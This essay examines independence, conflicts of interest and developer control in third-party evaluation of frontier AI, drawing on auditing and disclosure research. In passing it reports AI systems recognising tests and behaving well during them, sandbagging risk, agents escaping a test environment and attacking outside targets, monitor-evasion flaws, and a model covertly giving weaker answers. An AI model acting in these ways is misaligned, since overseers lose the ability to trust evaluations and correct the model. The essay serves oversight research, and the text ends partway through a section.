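# Independence and Conflicts of Interest in Third-Party AI Evaluation: Disclosed Influence and Control

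## What independence means when an outsider evaluates an AI system

Third-party AI evaluators are organisations that test an AI system, or review its developer's safety claims, without being part of the company that built it. They include nonprofits, companies and government institutes. Most of their work concerns frontier models, the most capable systems of their time, and the harm these models might do, such as helping with a biological or cyber attack or deceiving the people who oversee them. Regulators, customers and the public read the evaluators' reports but mostly cannot run the tests themselves, so they need a reason to trust the evaluators. The reason usually given is that the evaluator is independent of the developer.

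The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier AI models, sorts third-party evaluations into three kinds by purpose. In the first, the outsider confirms the developer's own assessment by re-running its tests or checking whether the results support the conclusions. In the second, the outsider tests the same safety claim with different methods, which can include trying to break the model's safeguards. In the third, the developer lacks a specialist, such as a biologist who can judge laboratory protocols, and brings one in to design a test.

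All of this requires things that the developer holds, such as unreleased models, training records and logs of how staff use the models internally. The developer often provides the funding too. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, conclude that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. The Forum describes much the same arrangement more favourably, saying that developers engage assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", presumably in the developers' own judgement.

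Journalists and companies often use "evaluation", "audit" and "certification" interchangeably, but the terms mean different things. In an evaluation, testers measure what a system does, or weigh the evidence for a claim about it, and report their findings. In an audit, an auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's claims or conduct meet criteria fixed beforehand. In certification, a recognised body formally attests that a product or organisation meets a standard. After people repeatedly mistook it for an auditor, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, stating that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything". US lawmakers have recently added another term, independent verification organization (IVO), for an evaluator that a public body has licensed or designated.

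### Conflicts of interest and the five threats

A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that could bias an evaluator's judgement, whether or not it does. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer has a conflict of interest even if they report every flaw in its model.

Financial auditors have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI evaluators, and their terms are useful here. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants' international code of ethics separates independence of mind from independence in appearance. Auditors have independence of mind when they reach their conclusions free of influences that would compromise their professional judgement. They have independence in appearance when a reasonable outsider who knew the relevant facts would not think that anything had compromised them. An evaluator who owns shares in the developer but judges its system scrupulously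 has only independence of mind. An evaluator who has no ties to the developer but privately hopes for a job there may have only independence in appearance. Since nobody can inspect an evaluator's state of mind, rules on shareholdings, fees and job moves mostly address independence in appearance.

The same code lists five threats to independence. The most familiar is self-interest, where the evaluator stands to gain or lose from the result. An AI evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer faces this threat each time a contract is up for renewal. A bonus for a favourable finding would be a more direct case. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, rules out any payment that depends on what the evaluator finds.

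Self-review is the threat that evaluators will judge their own earlier work too leniently. A specialist faces this threat if they design a biology test for a developer and later assess whether the developer's biology testing was sound. Real cases are less clear-cut. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that Apollo staff would assess the alignment of OpenAI's models from inside the company. Apollo had earlier worked with OpenAI to stress-test training meant to prevent scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. That history gives Apollo's staff useful knowledge, but it would become a self-review threat to the extent that they had to judge methods they had helped to shape.

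An advocacy threat arises when the evaluator promotes the developer's position. If an evaluator's director vouches for a model's safety at its launch, the evaluator will find it hard to publish a damaging result a month later. A familiarity threat develops more slowly. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks, and end up having to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

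Intimidation is pressure, real or perceived, that deters the evaluator from acting objectively. A developer could probably intimidate an evaluator without threatening a lawsuit, just by hinting that an unflattering report would end the evaluator's access to unreleased models. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for protection against retaliatory litigation and for funding that evaluators can rely on after they report unfavorable findings.

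### Influence and control

All five threats act on the evaluator's judgement. A developer can also leave that judgement alone and take the decision away from it.

Disclosed influence is a tie between the evaluator and the developer that readers have been told about, such as a fee, a shareholding, or a former job. Control is the developer's power to decide part of the evaluation, or to stop the evaluator from deciding it, whether or not that power is disclosed.

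Quillon, a developer, wants an outside check on its new coding agent before launch. It approaches the Fenwick Institute, a small nonprofit that wants to know whether the agent will switch off its own activity logs when logging slows it down.

- *Payment.* Quillon picks Fenwick over two other evaluators and sets the fee at $300,000, half of it due on delivery of the report.
- *Staffing.* Quillon vets Fenwick's team and turns down one researcher, who has criticised the company in public.
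- *Methods.* Fenwick drafts an evaluation plan, a record made before testing of the question, the system version, the methods, the evidence needed and the scoring rules. Quillon narrows the question. Fenwick may count only cases in which the agent had an explicit instruction to leave the logs on.
- *Access.* Quillon supplies a version of the agent from three weeks before the launch version, through an interface that hides the agent's written reasoning.
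- *Time.* Fenwick asks for six weeks. The launch date is fixed, and it gets nine days.
- *Evidence.* Fenwick asks for the logs of the agent's use inside Quillon. Quillon's staff choose forty transcripts and send those.
- *Scoring.* The agent disables the logs in 22 of 400 test tasks, or 5.5%. Quillon has a contractual right to strike out faulty tasks, and strikes out 15, all of them among the 22. The rate is now 7 in 385, or 1.8%.
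- *Publication.* Quillon has an approval right, a contractual power to stop all or part of the report from coming out. It removes the paragraph about the struck-out tasks and releases the rest two weeks after launch.

Nobody at Fenwick has lied or slanted a judgement. Fenwick accurately disclosed on the first page of the report that Quillon paid $300,000 for the work. A careful reader will discount the finding a little because of the fee, but cannot know that the figure was once three times as high.

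The test for control at each of these points has two parts: who can decide the matter against the evaluator's will, and whether the report would show it. The first part specifies "against the evaluator's will" because evaluators and developers have to talk to each other. If Quillon's engineers had pointed out a broken task and left Fenwick to decide what to do about it, that would have been help. The second part separates control that readers can allow for from control they cannot see.

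The same test applies to the terms of real evaluations. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, sets out the terms for one. For six weeks from early December 2026, Transluce staff will work inside OpenAI, reviewing the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour in its models.

| Decision | Who can decide it against Transluce's will | What readers will learn |
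|---|---|---|
| Access beyond the agreed models and records | OpenAI | What Transluce requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the conclusions |
| Which Transluce staff take part | OpenAI, which must approve them | That OpenAI held this power; the announcement contains no promise to report refusals |
| Redaction (removal of passages) of non-public information | OpenAI may request it; disputes go to OpenAI executives and a board committee | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
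| Publication of results on internal-only models | OpenAI, under a term of the agreement | That the restriction exists, but none of the results |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI still has considerable control, even though the tie would look slight on a disclosure form. Transluce has disclosed most of that control, keeps editorial control over the parts of its report that OpenAI doesn't control, and will give the board committee an unredacted version.

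Making a developer's control visible to readers has limits. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states at the top that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, could veto publication and redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if Anthropic had used the veto, there would have been no published review in which to disclose it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the following month, raised a different difficulty. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers this, and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The report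 therefore passes the second half of the test, but its readers still cannot check the reasoning.

### How evaluators come to be involved

Kalkar and colleagues describe two usual routes to third-party evaluation, and the developer sets the terms of both. In invited testing, the developer chooses to give an outsider access. It need not pay the outsider, but it can restrict what they report and decline to invite them again. Under a paid contract, the developer commissions the evaluation, which adds a financial conflict of interest.

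Government institutes evaluate AI systems without taking a fee from the developer. In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), then the American and British AI safety institutes, jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that October. Each institute ran its own tests, and together they covered biological and cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The testers were publicly funded, but Anthropic still had to give them access to the unreleased model.

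Outsiders in all these arrangements have typically received a finished model shortly before launch. This has become a serious weakness because newer models are better at recognising a test and may behave well during it. Evaluators told TechCrunch that they also wanted to examine intermediate versions saved during training (relayed in Ukrainian by Сизов, 2026, in *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки*). By comparing these versions, they could find out when a worrying behaviour first appeared. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research wanted to check whether a model had ever tried to undermine its own alignment training. He said the public currently relies entirely on the companies to investigate this and report it truthfully.

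Embedded evaluation is meant to meet that need by placing outside staff inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can "watch models take shape in training" and question employees directly. Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to it on September 12, 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities, partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that summer without being asked to. Since a promise to slow down is worth little if no outsider can verify it, he made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. They would check safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training processes as well as finished models. As a precedent, he cited bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's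 employees. The comparison makes the proposal look somewhat better than it is, because bank supervisors have state authority and do not need the bank's invitation.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge the same day. Neither company had yet told TechCrunch which evaluators would get access, when, or to what.

On September 29, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* uses the phrase "morally binding" and reports that federal legislation might follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as an instruction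 to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Anthropic says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators". That is a looser promise than employee-like access, and a company could keep it with a conventional paid contract.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic had also hired the consultancy Accenture, and stated that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four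 months, under what it calls scoped rules of access. Transluce wrote that its own access "is not comparable to 'employee-level'" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners and thought it plausible that the pilot satisfied the accord, but not that it satisfied the pledge of September 12.

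No outsider could hold either company to its pledge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that same November, Amodei (2026) listed embedded evaluators among five principles he wanted Congress to write into law.

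## Why disclosing a conflict of interest may not correct for it

Disclosing a conflict of interest is meant to let readers allow for it. In theory, someone who learns that Quillon paid Fenwick $300,000 trusts the report suitably less, and ends up about as well informed as if Fenwick had worked for nothing. Cain's doctoral thesis, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, lists what this requires. Readers must estimate how far the conflict has swayed the expert and correct their own judgement by that amount. The disclosure must also cause no harm of its own that readers fail to correct. Researchers have tested these requirements on students, doctors, auditors and financial advisers, with mixed results.

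### Coins in a jar

The thesis gives the full account of an experiment that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) published in an article with the same title. They recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some estimated the value of the coins in six jars and earned more for closer estimates. These estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds, from about three feet away. The other students acted as advisers. They could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

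The researchers paid one group of advisers more when the estimate was accurate and the other group more when it was too high, which gave the second group a conflict of interest. Half of the second group's estimators could read about this conflict in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion, and the other half were not told about it. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
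|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

With disclosure, advisers raised their suggestions by a further $4. Estimators seem to have trusted the suggestions less, but the gap between suggestion and estimate widened by less than $2.50, too little to offset the increase. The estimators' average error rose by about 30%. They also earned less, though the drop fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

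Cain offers two reasons why disclosure made the advisers worse. Advisers who expect a discount may exaggerate to offset it. They may also feel that misleading the estimators is fair because the estimators have been warned, which Cain calls moral licensing. The estimators' difficulty is that people find it hard to disregard a number they have seen. Cain and Moore showed 112 students figures that were 50% too high or too low, then asked them questions on topics such as the population of the United States. Some students also read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted an artificially high or low answer. The figures pulled the students' answers up or down, and the warnings made no significant difference.

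The coin experiment has a flaw, which Cain acknowledges. People tended to underestimate the value of the coins in the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. Estimators who knew of the conflict were almost exactly right on average, although their individual guesses were less accurate. Cain's follow-up, with 261 people, used local house prices, which the estimators had decent information about. On average, advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500, those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to disclose their conflict suggested $255,394.

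Sunita Sah later repeated the main house-price experiment from Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose their conflict of interest. Like Cain and colleagues, Sah found little or no sign that disclosure made the estimates of the people they advised less accurate. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that disclosure can make advice more biased, but weaker evidence that it leaves the people receiving the advice worse off.

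### Bias that the expert does not notice

The advisers in these experiments mostly knew that they were inflating their figures. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals are seldom this deliberate. They describe a process they call moral seduction, in which pressures build up gradually and most professionals never notice that they have begun to slant their conclusions.

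Part of the explanation is selective attention. People look for evidence that supports the conclusion they want and examine contrary evidence more harshly. They are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, which matters because auditors mostly approve or reject accounts that the client has prepared. Auditors also feel bound by their earlier approvals. The paper describes an auditor who approves an accounting practice that the rules barely permit. The next year the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor overlooks it, partly to justify the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor accepts a clear violation rather than admit the earlier errors, and by the fourth the auditor and the client are covering up together. An AI evaluator who reviews every new model from one developer could similarly accept a slightly weaker safety argument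 at each release.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested for this kind of bias in 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each auditor judged five ambiguous cases. Half imagined that the company in the case had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The auditors had reason to be on guard against bias, because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, which had audited Enron and shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

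In a second experiment, 112 people negotiated the sale of a fictional company in groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each. After advising their side, the agents privately gave the experimenters a valuation. They earned a bonus if it was close to the value set by a panel of professors, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Since this bias could only cost them money, they presumably believed their figures. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the panel's.

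Agents on a fixed fee were also biased, even though they gained nothing by favouring their side. This matters for AI evaluators because the AI Evaluator Forum's rule against payment that depends on findings would not have prevented those agents' bias. But the agents had first argued for one side, which evaluators are not supposed to do. The auditors are the closer comparison, and the effect on them was smaller. Their own views of the correct accounting also leaned towards the company that had hired them, but not by a statistically significant amount.

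If bias works like this, evaluators can disclose a tie but not how it has affected them, because they don't know. Even their sincere assurance that a fee did not affect the findings is weak evidence. Investigators won't find much evidence of bias either. At hearings in 2000, members of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) looked for an email or memo proving that consulting fees had corrupted an audit. The accounting industry's lobbyists pointed out that nobody had found one. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues reply that auditors with no corrupt intent would leave no such record. The reply is fair, but it also makes their theory hard to test on real audits, so the case for it depends largely on the experiments.

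The SEC wanted to ban auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audited. After heavy lobbying, it settled for making companies disclose the fees. It had adopted a similar disclosure rule in 1978 and dropped it four years later because it thought investors got too little use from it. The new rule did not prevent the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, though it had very little time to work.

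### When disclosure helps

Having to disclose a conflict can also make advisers more careful. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure reminds advisers of what they consider normal in their profession. Research participants playing financial advisers tended to give more biased advice when they disclosed, because they thought self-interest was the norm in finance. Participants playing medical advisers tended to give less biased advice. Disclosure typically also reduced bias in the advice of real financial and medical professionals, whose norms often put the client first. However, Sah warns in *Deep Professionalism* (2024) that a high sense of professionalism can contribute to more unethical behaviour.

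Reputation also seems to restrain advisers, though not always when combined with disclosure. In the experiments in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), clients chose among advisers based on the reputations they had built. The advisers showed little self-serving bias until the experimenters introduced disclosure, after which they biased their advice in ways that clients found hard to detect. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) examined whether the power to punish advisers might offset the harm from disclosure.

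Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, accept that feedback, sanctions and norms have reduced the perverse effects of disclosure in some experiments, but doubt that this applies widely. In their view, disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Patients get no such signal from a doctor who sincerely believes the biased advice.

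Disclosure is probably most useful before anyone gives advice, because it can deter advisers from taking on a conflict. The Association for Psychological Science's *No Conflict* describes an experiment in which some advisers could choose whether to take one on. Most chose the conflicted arrangement, which paid more, when they could keep it private, but far fewer did when they had to disclose it. An AI evaluator who must publish their shareholdings may likewise decide not to buy any shares. But evaluators need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and disclosure doesn't let them avoid that dependence.

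The best evidence that readers correct for a disclosed conflict of interest comes from *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012). In the study, 269 internists (specialists in adult medicine) read summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The trials varied in rigour, and the summaries named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health or no one as the funder. According to NEJM Clinician, the doctors had more confidence in the rigorous trials. They also had less confidence in industry-funded trials and were less willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. This discount did not depend on a trial's rigour, so even well-run industry trials lost credibility.

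Other studies have not found that readers discount research with disclosed industry funding. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented antipsychotic trial. The psychiatrists rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when industry funding was disclosed and 4.76 when it was not, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet they strongly agreed, at 8.0 out of 10, that a pharmaceutical company can influence study results. They also rated favourable results less credible than unfavourable ones, at 4.29 against 5.10. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, tested 354 French general practitioners on summaries of 75 real trials and found no large effect of disclosure, although their study could have missed a small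 one.

Kesselheim's doctors knew that the researchers were interested in funding disclosures, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), but the Dutch and French doctors did not, which may explain the results. Perhaps readers discount a tie when something draws their attention to it, and otherwise read past it. This is only a guess, because the doctors also came from different countries and specialties. Even readers whose job is to look for faults can pass over a disclosure. *Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers* (Maderer, 2019) describes a study in which journal reviewers gave similar ratings whether or not they saw the authors' disclosures, even when the authors had conflicts to report.

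To act on a disclosure, readers also need an alternative source. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes a field experiment at the Cleveland Clinic with about 1,900 patients. Before their appointment, some received a letter disclosing their doctor's industry ties if these were worth $20,000 or more. Afterwards 57% of patients knew about the ties, but they trusted their doctors as much as patients who had received no such letter did. Sah suggests that they were motivated to keep trusting a doctor who would have been hard to replace.

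### From advisers to AI evaluators

None of the experiments described here used AI evaluators, who only partly resemble the participants. AI evaluators are professionals, so the restraint that Sah found in real advisers may well apply to them. But Sah's professionals put their clients first, and it is unclear whether an AI evaluator's client is the developer, who signs the contract, or the public, which relies on the report. If evaluators think of the developer as the client, reminding them of their duty to clients could increase their bias toward the developer.

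Concern for reputation may not correct for a conflict of interest either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, the people who needed good advice chose the advisers, but in AI evaluation the developer usually chooses the evaluator, and it may prefer one with a reputation for being easy to work with. In a field experiment in Gujarat, environmental auditors reported more truthfully once factories no longer chose and paid them, which suggests that who chooses the evaluator matters a good deal.

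Disclosure can pressure people to follow advice they distrust, though readers of a published evaluation should feel very little of this pressure because they aren't face to face with the evaluator. In some of Sah's experiments, advisers were rewarded for recommending the worse of two lotteries. Disclosing the reward raised the share of people who took their advice from 52% to 81%. After disclosure, people trusted the advice less but felt awkward about depriving the adviser of the money. People who learned of the conflict from a third party felt less pressure.

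Disclosing a bias can also make advice more persuasive, and this subtler effect may apply better to AI evaluation. Sah and colleagues showed about 450 men a video of a surgeon explaining treatments for prostate cancer. When the surgeon admitted to a bias towards surgery, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% when he did not, apparently because the admission made him sound more expert. When an AI evaluator discloses that its staff spent four months inside the developer, that also sounds like a qualification. Readers who want a second opinion will often find that no other evaluator had the same access.

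### Why control is harder to correct for

If a fee is disclosed, readers at least know that the evaluator had a reason to be lenient. But a developer that controls which reports are published can mislead readers even if every evaluator is competent and unbiased.

Suppose that Quillon's new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A test catches 80% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. If each is tested once, 40 dangerous models and 760 safe ones pass. Of the 800 models that pass, 40 are dangerous, so one favourable report lowers the chance that Quillon's model is dangerous from 20% to 5%.

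Now suppose Quillon commissions the test from three evaluators, none of whom knows about the others. It publishes a single favourable report if it gets one, and withholds the rest. A dangerous model fails all three tests with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The other 49% of the time, Quillon has a favourable report to publish.

| Tests commissioned | Dangerous models with a favourable report, out of 200 | Safe models with a favourable report, out of 800 | Chance of danger, given a favourable report |
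|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 760 | 5% |
| 3 | 98 | 800 | 11% |
| 10 | 179 | 800 | 18% |

For *n* tests, the chance of danger after a favourable report is

0.2 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) ÷ [0.2 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.05ⁿ)].

As *n* grows, this approaches 20%, the reader's starting estimate. The published report can be identical in every row of the table, with the same method, result and accurate statement that Quillon paid $300,000.

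An ordinary conflict of interest is easier to correct for. If readers suspected that the fee had made Fenwick so lenient that it caught danger only 60% of the time, they would put the chance of danger at about 10%. The 60% might be wrong, but they could check it against Fenwick's record on other models. That record wouldn't help them correct for selective publication, because Fenwick did nothing wrong. General suspicion wouldn't solve the problem either. Readers who thought that one, three and ten tests were equally likely would put the chance of danger at about 12%, which is too high for a developer that ran one test and too low for one that ran ten. The doctors in the Kesselheim study applied a similar blanket discount to industry trials.

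The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, so one evaluator missing a danger doesn't make another more likely to miss it. If every evaluator would miss the same danger, perhaps because the model recognises tests and behaves well during them, then repeating the test gives Quillon no extra chances of a pass and the answer stays at 5%. Real tests probably fall between these two cases. The calculation also assumes that readers know the error rates and that Quillon doesn't change the model between tests. If Quillon had fixed a fault after the first bad result, a later pass would be stronger evidence that the model is safe.

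Some AI developers have already selected results in a similar way, by testing several model variants privately on a public leaderboard and publishing only the best score. Contracts with researchers have let drug companies withhold unfavorable trial results.

Readers need to know how many tests Quillon commissioned to correct their estimate of the chance of danger. The number alone would raise it from 5% to the correct 11%. Knowing every result would be far more informative, because the chance of danger is 0.2% after three passes, 15% after two passes and a failure, and 93% after one pass and two failures. Readers who know only that Quillon ran three tests and got at least one pass have to use 11% in all three cases.

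Fenwick can't supply this information, because it knows only about its own test. Quillon could, but readers would have to trust that its list was complete. A public register would be more reliable if evaluators had to enter each test before starting it, with the model version and method, and add the result later. Recording the version would let readers distinguish a repeated test of the same model from a test of a repaired one. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to issue their findings "whether favorable or unfavorable", which would have much the same effect if it applied to every evaluator that a developer could hire. A register would also let readers learn from a missing report. If they knew that Quillon had commissioned three tests and could not produce one favourable result, they would put the chance of danger at 99.9%. Without the register, they would not know that anyone had tested the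 model, and would still put the chance at 20%.

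## Control over methods, access and testing time

A public register would reveal which tests Quillon had withheld, but not that Quillon had made every test easy to pass. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades because drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products.

### Sponsored drug trials

In 2017 Andreas Lundh and four colleagues published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. The review pools 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

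| Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

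A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50% of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the industry-sponsored ones did. The range for harms is so wide that the figure is nearly useless.

Yet the sponsored studies did not score worse on the standard quality checks. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how well researchers randomised patients, hid the next assignment from recruiters, followed patients up, or reported the outcomes they had measured. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment. An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, found that the odds of a result favouring the sponsor were about four times as high in company-sponsored studies, but none of the 13 papers that examined methods rated industry-funded research as poorer.

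Medical Xpress (2017) lists the explanations that Lundh and colleagues suggested: how sponsors frame the question, design and conduct the study, analyse the data, choose which results to report, and put a favourable "spin" on the conclusions. Lundh gave ScienceNordic an example of a favourable design when discussing an earlier version of the review. A company can test its new drug against an older one that is no longer the standard treatment, or against a low dose of a rival drug. Such a trial can be perfectly randomised and blinded and still make the new drug look better than it is. Quality checks miss this because they cover how well the researchers made the comparison, not whether it was the right one.

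Some of the gap may arise without bias, because sponsors were not assigned to trials at random and companies may tend to pay for trials of products they have good reason to think will work. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Lundh and colleagues still concluded that sponsorship leads to more favourable findings, through biases that the standard checks don't detect.

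A drug company can make its drug look better by comparing it with too low a dose of a rival drug. An AI developer could similarly have an evaluator test its safeguards against last year's attacks. The safeguards would look stronger than they are, even if the evaluator ran thousands of trials, scored them blind and reported every result.

### What the developer can decide beforehand

Fenwick accurately answered the question as Quillon had narrowed it, but readers could easily think the answer applies to the broader question. If the report states the exact question, readers can catch this error, but they won't learn that Fenwick wanted to ask a different one.

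*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a case in which the scope of a claim mattered. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. In July 2026, its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitors didn't catch the attack because the ones that read a model's reasoning weren't running on the cybersecurity tests involved. An evaluator hired only to check the 0.1% figure might well have confirmed it.

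Control over the risk area leads to errors of omission. If Quillon commissions a biology test and no cyber test, the report will be correct about biology but will omit hacking. Readers who have a list of the main risks can notice the omission, but they can't tell whether Quillon skipped the cyber test because it expected a bad result.

The choice of model version can make results misleading. A version from three weeks before launch may be less capable than the one the public gets. A version with safeguards on may refuse a dangerous request that it could otherwise answer, which hides what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. Testing only a version without safeguards overstates the risk from the product as sold. Uuk (2026) therefore asks the European Commission for access to versions with and without safeguards in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations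 and Enforcement Proceedings*. Readers can detect a mismatch only if the evaluator names the exact version it tested and the developer names the version it released.

Tools matter because an AI agent is a model plus software that lets it run code, search files or retry a failed step. Better software can raise an agent's score a great deal without any change to the model. If Quillon gives Fenwick only basic tools, a low score may look like a lack of ability in the model. If the report lists the tools, an expert reader might notice the problem, but would need to know what Quillon's own engineers use.

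Evaluators with shallow access can miss problems hidden in a model or in a company's systems. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025, it warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance. In March 2026 a METR researcher working inside Anthropic found that changing a single setting made an AI agent's activity look as if it came from somewhere else, so Anthropic's monitors mostly ignored it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Readers can learn from a well-written report how deep the access went, but not what deeper access would have uncovered.

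Short testing periods make rare failures easy to miss. If a tester runs *n* tasks and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. If Fenwick had seen no failures in its 400 tasks, the rate could still have been up to 0.75%. At the same pace, it could have run about 1,870 tasks in the six weeks it asked for, and seeing no failures in those would have lowered the limit to 0.16%. For an agent that performs a million tasks a day, these limits allow up to 7,500 and 1,600 daily failures. Readers can calculate the limit if the report gives the number of tasks, but it is harder for them to account for tests that Fenwick didn't have time to design.

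Most of these restrictions make a dangerous model more likely to pass. The test in the earlier example caught 80% of dangerous models, so a pass lowered the chance that Quillon's model was dangerous from 20% to 5%. If an old version, poor tools and a short deadline cut the share it catches to 30%, a pass would lower the chance only to about 16%. Readers would need the 30% figure to correct for this, and Fenwick may not know it either, because it has never run the better test.

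### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

An evaluator can have the right model version and plenty of time, and still not know whether the model failed a task or the developer stopped it from succeeding. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, which gives safety details, described an unusual safeguard. When Anthropic's systems detected a request about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train a large model, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well than it could, and the safeguard was "not visible to the user".

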